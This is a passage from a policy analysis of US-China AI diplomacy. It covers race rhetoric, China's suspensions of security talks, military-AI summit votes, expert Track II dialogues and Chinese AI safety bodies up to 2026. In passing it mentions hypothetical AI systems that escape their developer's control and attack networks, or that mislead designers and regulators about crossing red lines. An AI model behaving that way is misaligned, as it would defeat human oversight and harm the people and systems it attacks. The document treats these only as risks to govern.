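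The clearest statement in the critics' favour came from Aalok Mehta of CSIS, who told The Times in May 2026 that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as "a winner-takes-all race". This is the mechanism the critics describe. But later that month the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Race framing may have discouraged officials from proposing talks, but it did not stop Trump from agreeing to them.

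US officials' language was also milder in 2023 and 2024 than it became later. Biden's officials summed up their China policy as "invest, align and compete", and Sullivan spoke of managing competition. Chinese negotiators in Geneva may have raised no complaints about race rhetoric because they had heard less of it from their American counterparts. The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI came out three days after the Lima meeting.

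## China's record of suspending and declining security talks

The Americans who came back disappointed from Geneva blamed China's lack of interest in extreme risks. A stronger version of their argument is that Geneva fits a pattern in which Beijing grants security talks when relations are good and withdraws them when another country offends it. If so, softer American rhetoric about AI would not have kept a dialogue going for long, because Beijing would have walked out at the next dispute over Taiwan. Most of the evidence comes from military and nuclear talks, which have a longer history than talks on AI.

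### Cancelled talks and an unanswered call

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to its contacts with foreign governments. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under an agreement on military conduct at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal immigration, legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs. OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022) described the measures as part of a promised series of steps to punish the United States.

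None of the eight measures concerned AI, but Beijing did suspend climate talks over a visit that had nothing to do with the climate. Climate change is a fairly close parallel to AI risk, since it endangers both countries and neither can deal with it alone. The suspension came two months before the October 2022 chip rules and nearly four months before ChatGPT's release, so neither the rules nor the excitement about AGI that followed ChatGPT can explain it.

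Six months later, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused to talk during the crisis (CNN, 2023). A Chinese military spokesman said that by using force against a civilian balloon, the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023).

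The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that the two militaries had a hotline for this kind of moment, and describes Beijing as suspicious of how Washington uses such lines. One likely reason is that a reliable hotline makes close patrols safer for the country that sends them, and American ships and aircraft operate near China far more than Chinese ones do near America. Even so, the two governments need a crisis line most when relations are bad. If Beijing will only answer when relations are good, an AI incident channel could fail in the same way, however well they design it.

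### One round of nuclear talks

On 6 November 2023, Chinese and American officials met in Washington for their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). In June 2023, Sullivan had said the Americans wanted details of the size and scope of China's nuclear forces, notice of missile launches and more openness about the growth of its arsenal. They got very little of this, and a senior American official quoted in Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks* called the meeting constructive because it had happened at all, but would not call it substantive.

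Nine days after the first round, Biden and Xi agreed that consultations on arms control should continue, but no second round took place. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it would "hold off" on the consultations. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which he said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, together worth just over $1 billion. The largest, for $360 million, was for drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking a target.

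Taiwan may have been partly a pretext. Lin spoke eight months after the first meeting, and American officials had already been complaining for several weeks that China was declining another round. If China got little from the first meeting, it might have welcomed a reason to skip the next.

Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, offers an explanation more favorable to Beijing and to the critics of race framing. Lin also referred to other, unspecified American acts, and Kulacki thinks Lin meant the whole policy of treating China as a "strategic competitor", including tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China's coast. In his account, the Chinese delegation saw no sign in November that Washington would give up strategic competition, and the Americans saw no sign of openness about warheads.

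This is plausible, but Lin's own words fit it only loosely. When a reporter at the same press conference asked him about tighter chip controls, he condemned them as "malicious attempts to block and suppress" China's semiconductor industry but did not connect them to the arms control talks. Even if Kulacki is right, the obstacle he describes is much broader than the way Americans talked about AI.

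### Why Beijing holds back

Sullivan complained in 2023 that China would not "compartmentalize" arms control, meaning keep it separate from other disputes. Beijing has a practical reason not to, because Washington wanted the nuclear talks more than Beijing did, and cancelling them let Beijing show anger about Taiwan while losing little. This suggests that Beijing would be less likely to cancel talks it valued for their own sake, although the climate talks show that it will sometimes give up those too.

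Openness is also much riskier for China than for the United States, because China's arsenal is smaller. Reuters gave the Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal at the time as 500 warheads, against about 3,700 for the United States. A country with a small arsenal relies partly on its rival not knowing exactly how many weapons it has or where they are, because a rival with that knowledge could plan to destroy them all in a first strike.

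The same reasoning probably applies to AI. If China has less computing power, disclosing how much it has and where would help the United States target its next export controls. But the weaker side also has more to gain from limits on the stronger one, so it may resist inspection and still want an agreement. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the United States firmly opposed global governance of the technology, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

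### The meetings on military AI

China was still willing to take part in an international meeting on military AI that included the United States. Less than two weeks after refusing Austin's call, it attended the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the summit's non-binding "call to action".

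At the summit, the Chinese envoy Tan Jian urged governments not to use AI to pursue "absolute military advantage and hegemony" (CGTN, 2023). This is one of the few Chinese objections from these years to what a country might want from AI, rather than to a particular restriction, so it is evidence for the race-framing explanation. However, China signed despite this objection.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a longer "blueprint for action". Asked about the summit, the foreign ministry pointed to China's own proposals on AI governance and gave no reason for the refusal, according to Fox News (2024). Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* attributes the refusal mainly to a clause on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons.

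Two months later, China accepted a sentence on the same subject in Lima, possibly because the wording was narrower. The Seoul clause, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), called for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. China's refusal in Seoul therefore doesn't show that it rejected human control altogether.

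By the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, the United States had also stopped signing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text on the day. The list later published in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names and includes neither China nor the United States. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), this text omitted the need for human control over nuclear decisions, so the clause that troubled China in Seoul can't be why it refused again, and China's reason is unclear. The Dutch defence minister described a general "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible rules but fear that they will limit themselves more than their adversaries will.

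The table also includes related votes at the UN General Assembly. The sources are Human Rights Watch (2024) for votes on autonomous weapons, United Nations records for military AI, and both Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) and RSIS for nuclear command.

| Text | China | United States | Others who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Israel; accounts differ on how many others |
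| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | About 30 countries |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed; India, Israel, Poland and Ukraine were among those abstaining |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Neither opposed nor abstained | In favour | Russia and North Korea opposed |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Opposed | Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi opposed |
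| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Opposed or abstained | Opposed | Every other nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained |
| REAIM pathways to action, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | About 40 countries |

China's record is mixed, but it isn't much worse than America's, and since 2025 it has been slightly better. Several of China's refusals also look less unusual when compared with the other countries in the table. No nuclear-armed state supported the 2025 resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. RSIS considers the vote consistent with these states' general reluctance to accept conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. China and the United States had told each other in Lima that humans should make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, but neither would support a broader commitment involving other countries.

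Chinese officials say they prefer to govern AI through the UN, and the votes on military AI are consistent with that. Developing countries have a larger voice at the UN than at an invitation-only summit, and China usually has more support among them than the United States. The preference can also be convenient, because some UN talks, including those in Geneva on autonomous weapons, work by consensus. Any one country can block a result, so a government can take part for years with little risk of having to accept a rule. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in July 2024 that China was taking an active part in the Geneva talks (ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*).

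### Whether a friendlier framing would have helped

The reply is right about the suspensions. Pelosi would have gone to Taiwan, and Washington would have sold the island weapons, even if no American had described AI as a race. By the stated-reasons test, these episodes fall under the explanation based on Chinese policy and conduct, because the grievance each time was Taiwan or, in 2023, the balloon. None of the refusals was a response to a chip rule, and Beijing reopened several channels in late October and early November 2023, including working groups on economics and finance, as Pacific Forum recounts, within weeks of Washington tightening the chip controls.

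It is much less clear that China's habit of suspending talks blocked any agreement on AI. The July 2024 suspension did not extend to AI, since Beijing agreed to a second round of AI talks that August and to the Lima statement in November. But this is only one case, and the arms sales that prompted it caused less anger than Pelosi's visit. If regular AI talks had existed in August 2022, Beijing would probably have suspended them along with the climate talks.

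Such a suspension might not have lasted. In November 2023, about 15 months after China cancelled military contacts, Biden and Xi agreed to restore them. China's conduct can therefore explain gaps in a dialogue better than it can explain why there was no dialogue for most of the decade.

American conduct after January 2025 gives critics of race framing some of their better evidence. The United States backed the UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, saying it risked creating "a global governance regime". Klare considers the change consistent with Trump's call to win a race for global dominance in AI. The United States also let the initiative on responsible military AI that it had launched in The Hague come to a stop. Cooperation fell as the language about a race hardened, which is what the race-framing explanation predicts.

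But the same administration was hostile to international rules. Just Security notes that its defence strategy dismissed the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction, and a government with that view might have voted no even without a race with China. The administration was also more willing to deal with China directly. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement from their meeting includes this.

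The call China left unanswered in 2023 is most worrying as a precedent for an AI incident channel. A friendlier framing of AI competition would have done little to reduce Beijing's suspicion of hotlines, which seems to come from military encounters. An AI channel might still work better than a military one. In 2023 the United States called just after shooting down China's balloon. Beijing would have a stronger reason to answer a warning that an AI system had escaped its developer's control and was attacking Chinese networks, because the warning would be immediately useful.

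China's dislike of transparency is a more serious obstacle to a verified limit on AI training than its suspensions of talks. China would not give the United States basic facts about its warheads, and inspectors checking such a limit would need to know much more about its data centres. Different American language would not have changed the fact that China was behind and had more to lose by revealing it. Disclosure might have been less dangerous for China if the United States had stopped trying to keep the largest possible lead, but that would have been a change in policy as well as in language.

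## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

While the two governments suspended talks or let them lapse, American and Chinese experts kept meeting privately. Participants in these Track II dialogues couldn't commit their governments to anything, so the dialogues show roughly what the experts could agree on under less political pressure.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Talk of an arms race helped start the longest-running of these dialogues, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run since October 2019. At a public event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's American founders, said the arms-race metaphor was "really live" when planning began. He feared that two rivals building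 up military AI without talking could end up in a conflict neither wanted.

The delegates were well connected. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general, describe leading the first three rounds. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later took over the American delegation. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings.

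The participants kept most of their early discussions private. Before the early rounds, each delegation wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things the delegations did, because a country that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to skimp on safety too. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed scenarios about accidents, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by mistake, and made sure nobody could tell which country was at fault. In some of the later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

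According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the delegations had agreed by April 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules on sparing civilians and using proportionate force. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Agreeing on definitions was slow. The two teams discussed the first six terms of a glossary in February 2024, more than four years after they first met. For terms such as "autonomy" and "lethality", they compared the definitions each government had published and did not try to write a common one. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, pointed out that the five main nuclear powers had needed ten years for a glossary of nuclear terms.

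Other subjects remained unsettled. Xiao said that falling trust and fierce technological competition had made it harder to agree on practical steps to reassure each other's militaries. The delegations also had different expectations of AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said that Chinese experts strongly disagree about this. Brookings suggested leaving some questions to governments, such as what to do when a fake video made in one country spreads in the other.

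### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed to much more ambitious proposals. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting just before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes four meetings, and the organisers planned a fifth for early 2026.

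| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems, with domestic registration and international audits |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
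| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

The Beijing meeting produced the best-known result. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
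- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country's companies would get access to world markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. They also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

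Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. They included ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but nobody from a leading American AI company. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

The Beijing statement avoids the questions that most divide the two governments. It doesn't specify how large a training run must be to require registration, who would carry out the audits, or how armed forces should use AI. It calls for preventing the spread of the most dangerous technologies while "ensuring broad access" to AI's benefits. An American official could read the first goal as support for chip controls, and a Chinese official could read the second as an objection to them.

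### The companies' meetings in Geneva

The Financial Times revealed in January 2024 that American AI companies had also been talking to Chinese experts. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarises its report. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East, arranged the meetings.

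The largest Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily. The American companies were therefore not talking to their main Chinese competitors, and any understanding about holding back a dangerous system would not have included the Chinese firms most likely to build one. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI.

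The press reports describe the participants' aims but no agreement. The participants wanted to discuss risks, encourage spending on safety research and find a scientific route to safer advanced systems. One source told the Financial Times that there was no way to set international safety standards without agreement among the participants. According to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), they planned further meetings on technical proposals for making AI conform to the laws and culture of "each society". This wording let them set aside the argument over whether AI should serve liberal or Communist Party values, which the National Security Commission on AI had put at the centre of the competition.

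### Joint research papers

American and Chinese researchers also work together on AI safety outside any organised dialogue. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) counts the AI safety papers that Americans co-wrote with researchers from each foreign country, by year. A paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain. The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

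China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent partner in 2017 and stayed first through 2022, when the series ends. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author. Two of Bucknall's co-authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, so they have some interest in showing that cooperation is possible, though this kind of count is fairly easy to check.

China rose to first place in the same year that, according to Transformer, Americans began to fear losing an AI race. The early race language evidently did not stop scientists from working together. But the ranking is a crude measure, because China could remain the largest partner even if the number of joint papers fell, and it has so many AI researchers that it would rank high even if many Americans avoided them. The series also ends just as the chip controls began and before most of the official talk about AGI, so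 it can't show whether either harmed collaboration.

### Influence on governments

The dialogue result most likely to have reached official policy is the sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima. Kahl said in January 2025 that human control of nuclear launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and that he and his colleagues were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, who was paying for the dialogue, went further and attributed the presidents' progress to the glossary. But the delegations had agreed on the nuclear principle months before they published the glossary in August 2024.

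The order of events is consistent with the dialogues having had some influence, but doesn't prove it. The delegations had their shared position by April 2024, seven months before Lima. But the National Security Commission on AI had already recommended a similar pledge in 2021. Human control was already American policy, so only the Chinese government needed persuading.

The wording is slightly better evidence. The experts agreed only about the *final decision* to use nuclear weapons, which is as narrow as the Lima sentence that China accepted after declining the broader text in Seoul. The experts may have found the version that Beijing could accept, but it is at least as likely that the Chinese delegates already knew how far their government would go. Kahl had also recently left the Pentagon, so ideas may have passed from governments to the dialogue as easily as the other way.

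The commission's 2021 report shows a more modest kind of influence. It treated Chinese experts' activity in Track II dialogues as a sign that Beijing might want official talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had held two of its first three rounds in 2020. The dialogues gave American officials a reason to believe Beijing might accept an offer of talks, although Washington did not make one until 2023.

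IDAIS has fewer demonstrable results. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the host organisation's own report, says that the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Two months later, the Chinese delegation at the official talks in Geneva reportedly dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical. These may have been different officials, but polite enthusiasm towards the scientists was a poor guide to what China's negotiators would say.

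The scientists who met in Venice proposed that national AI safety authorities cooperate on registering models and reporting incidents (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel. The similarity is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the agreement, because Xi and Wang Yi had reportedly considered a "red phone" for AI emergencies at Woodside in 2023, before the Venice meeting.

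The unofficial talks also did little to prepare the official ones, although American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI for more than four years by the time the governments met in 2024. China-US Focus credits the unofficial talks with "laying an important foundation" for dialogue between the governments. Yet Ryan Hass, a former White House China official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls the 2024 meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says it lacked diplomatic preparation and that the two delegations arrived expecting different agendas.

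### The cost of taking part

Some Americans treated contact with Chinese experts as suspicious in itself. The Virginia Star reported in its headline on the Geneva meetings that American firms had worked "covertly" with the Chinese, although the organisers had briefed the White House beforehand. The Star is only one partisan outlet, but Sanders was similarly attacked in 2026 for appearing with two Chinese scientists. The participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue were discreet at first, which suggests that they too expected trouble, though Meserole says the discretion was meant to build trust.

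Chinese participants describe the difficulty differently. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the discussions "progressed haltingly" from 2019 to 2024 because of strategic differences between the countries. At the January 2025 event, Xiao Qian said more specifically that talking became harder as sanctions increased. This complaint is about American actions, as are Chinese officials' complaints about the chip controls.

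By 2026 Xiao was also blaming American language. In the Tsinghua centre's report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she wrote that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominated many policy discussions in the United States. *Beyond the AI Race*, a separate essay by Xiao, argues that the race narrative makes it "politically difficult" to propose cooperation without appearing to give up an advantage. This is close to the critics' account, and it comes from a Chinese participant with years of experience in these talks. But she is a scholar, not an official, and she lists export controls and investment restrictions alongside the rhetoric.

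The experts kept meeting despite the difficulties. The Brookings–Tsinghua group held 11 rounds in the five years to January 2025, and Xiao and colleagues count 14 by June 2026. That is about one round every six months, a pace the group maintained as official race language hardened. Chinese and Western groups held about a dozen discussions of various kinds from 2023 to September 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

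In the spring of 2026, three American policy researchers also travelled to China to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write that they "made the American case" on the subject and found a basis for structured dialogue. The phrase "the American case" may have helped protect them from accusations of being soft on China.

### Whether politics was the obstacle

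If experts from both countries could agree on red lines, perhaps only politics kept their governments from doing the same. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is good evidence for this where regular talks are concerned, because it continued through the pandemic, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the chip controls and a change of American president. Language, culture and different views of AGI clearly did not make conversation impossible, so something else must have kept the governments from continuing their talks after May 2024.

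The experts also had an easier task than officials. R. David Edelman, another American participant, says one value of Track II is that governments have "total deniability" about the results. A scientist who signs a call for registering large training runs doesn't have to disclose any data centres. Organisers also tend to choose people who will agree. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, focuses on events about catastrophic risks from advanced AI that are attended mainly by people with a technical background. Scientists who accept an invitation to discuss losing control of AI probably already take the danger seriously.

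Chinese participants probably had at least tacit permission too. Fu Ying signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and the Shanghai signatories included two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry. None of the dialogues' documents show that Beijing approved the texts, but people in such positions were unlikely to sign anything their government strongly opposed. The statements are therefore weaker evidence of independent scientific opinion but stronger evidence of what Beijing would tolerate, which included prominent figures endorsing international audits and limits on self-improving AI. Beijing risked little by allowing this, since it remained free to ignore the statements.

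The dialogues also produced more modest results as their subjects came closer to what governments control. IDAIS produced sweeping proposals about future AI systems. The Brookings–Tsinghua group, whose leaders included a retired general and a former Pentagon official, discussed weapons that both countries were developing and agreed on little beyond general principles. If political language had been the only obstacle, meeting privately should have made it easier to agree on practical military measures too. Xiao says that tension between the governments also affected the private talks, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of politics from that of the subject's difficulty.

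The expert agreements are very weak evidence that politics prevented a verified limit. The scientists in Venice called for more research on verification, which suggests that they did not think the existing methods were good enough. Even if the agreements show that politics prevented regular talks, they don't show that race framing did, because politics also included Taiwan, sanctions and an American election.

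## China's own AI safety institutions, 2023–2025

American race framing could have prevented cooperation on AI risk only if Beijing had some interest in cooperating. The Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements were clearly worried about losing control of AI, but they couldn't commit their government. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese agencies and organisations close to them issued rules, principles and pledges, and set up new bodies. Analysts disagree about whether these steps showed real worry about AI or a wish for more influence over how the world governs it.

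### How to tell concern from talk

Governments will call for safe AI whether or not they are worried about AI risk, because doing so requires no sacrifice and pleases other governments. A costly signal shows which governments are worried, because it requires a sacrifice that only they would think worthwhile.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is seriously concerned about AI risk. If a concerned government and an indifferent one would both sign a declaration, Beijing's signature should not change that estimate. But suppose a concerned government would certainly open a large testing institute, while an indifferent one would do so only one time in four. If Beijing opens the institute, the official should raise the estimate to 80%.

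Spending money, assigning staff or restricting its own companies is evidence that a country is concerned about AI risk only if that concern would explain the action. China's heavy spending on censorship shows how much it cares about political control, but it isn't evidence of how much it fears runaway AI.

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*), which makes China's AI safety institutions harder to judge. Chinese officials may use the word for catastrophic AI failures, ordinary cybersecurity or the control of political content. Here, "safety" means only preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

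### Strict rules about content

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have the strongest enforcement behind them. Seven agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, issued these rules in July 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. Inspectors can ask how the algorithm works and where its training data came from, and regulators can suspend the service.

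None of the 24 articles mentions loss of control or help with building weapons. The rules also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a company could train a dangerous system for its own use without breaking them. This exemption suggests that the regulator was more worried about what citizens read than about runaway AI.

Chinese standard-setters briefly considered going further. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in an updated safety standard but removed the reference in a later draft, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

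### Statements by the leadership

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for international governance. One was to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a phrase that government advisers had used in 2021. This principle addresses loss of control, but it placed no duty on any company, and Xi announced it a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, when China had an obvious reason to look responsible. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would shut China out of international AI governance.

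The Communist Party's leaders addressed AI safety again in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In the official English text, they call on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds closer to binding regulation.

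The leaders put this clause in a passage on public safety, near food safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that they had large-scale dangers in mind. The official commentary is less clear, because it mentions jobs, privacy and international relations but not catastrophic risk.

The plenum text is better evidence than the Initiative because it was written mainly for Party officials, to whom Beijing had no need to appear responsible. But the text names no agency or deadline, and the follow-up was modest. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a later revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

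### The safety framework and the companies' pledge

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a revision a year later. The revision covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the revision's warning that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The revision's drafters suggest keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building "circuit breakers and one-click control" for emergencies. According to China Daily (2025), a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival.

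The framework is voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards faster than the United States would. Some standards based on the first version were in force by October 2025. The ones they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content, so the earliest standards were again about information.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese officials and developers. TC260 published both versions in English as well as Chinese, which suggests a diplomatic purpose, but it released the revision at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework is hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners, even though Beijing gave up little by issuing it.

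In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the commitments. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes them as a domestic version of the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit, where signatories promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. The Chinese commitments are voluntary, though a company that ignored them might displease the ministry.

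### A safety institute without its own staff

In August 2024, Sheehan wrote that a Chinese counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes would be an especially strong signal to watch for. Six months later, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside a summit in Paris. CnAISDA brings together Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several state research bodies.

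At the launch, CnAISDA's organisers proposed early warning thresholds for AI systems "that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". That was more explicit than India or France had been when they announced their own institutes a month earlier.

But Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said CnAISDA had government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself doesn't seem to.

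CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Beijing made one small concession by engaging with other countries' institutes outside the UN, its preferred forum.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

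Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and warned of an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the proposal as a challenge to American influence over AI rules. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the details were vague at the time.

WAICO has since become the most substantial of China's international AI bodies. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, its future headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined, but the United States is not a member. WAICO has a council and a secretariat but was still settling its leadership that summer, according to SESEC's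 *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses.

Beijing has spent real money on WAICO, but this shows that it wants to lead developing countries on AI, not that it fears the technology. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds common technical standards and open-source software. The founders mention safety only in general terms.

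| Measure | Issued by | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Resources or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, July 2023 | Seven government agencies | Neither | Inspections and suspension of services |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi Jinping | Loss of control, in one phrase | The leadership's word |
| Third Plenum text, July 2024 | Communist Party leadership | Probably large-scale dangers, but neither by name | Authority over officials; no agency named |
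| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | TC260, under the Cyberspace Administration | Both, in the 2025 version | Voluntary, but a basis for later standards |
| Company commitments, December 2024 | Industry alliance guided by a ministry | A domestic version of the Seoul pledges on risk thresholds | Voluntary |
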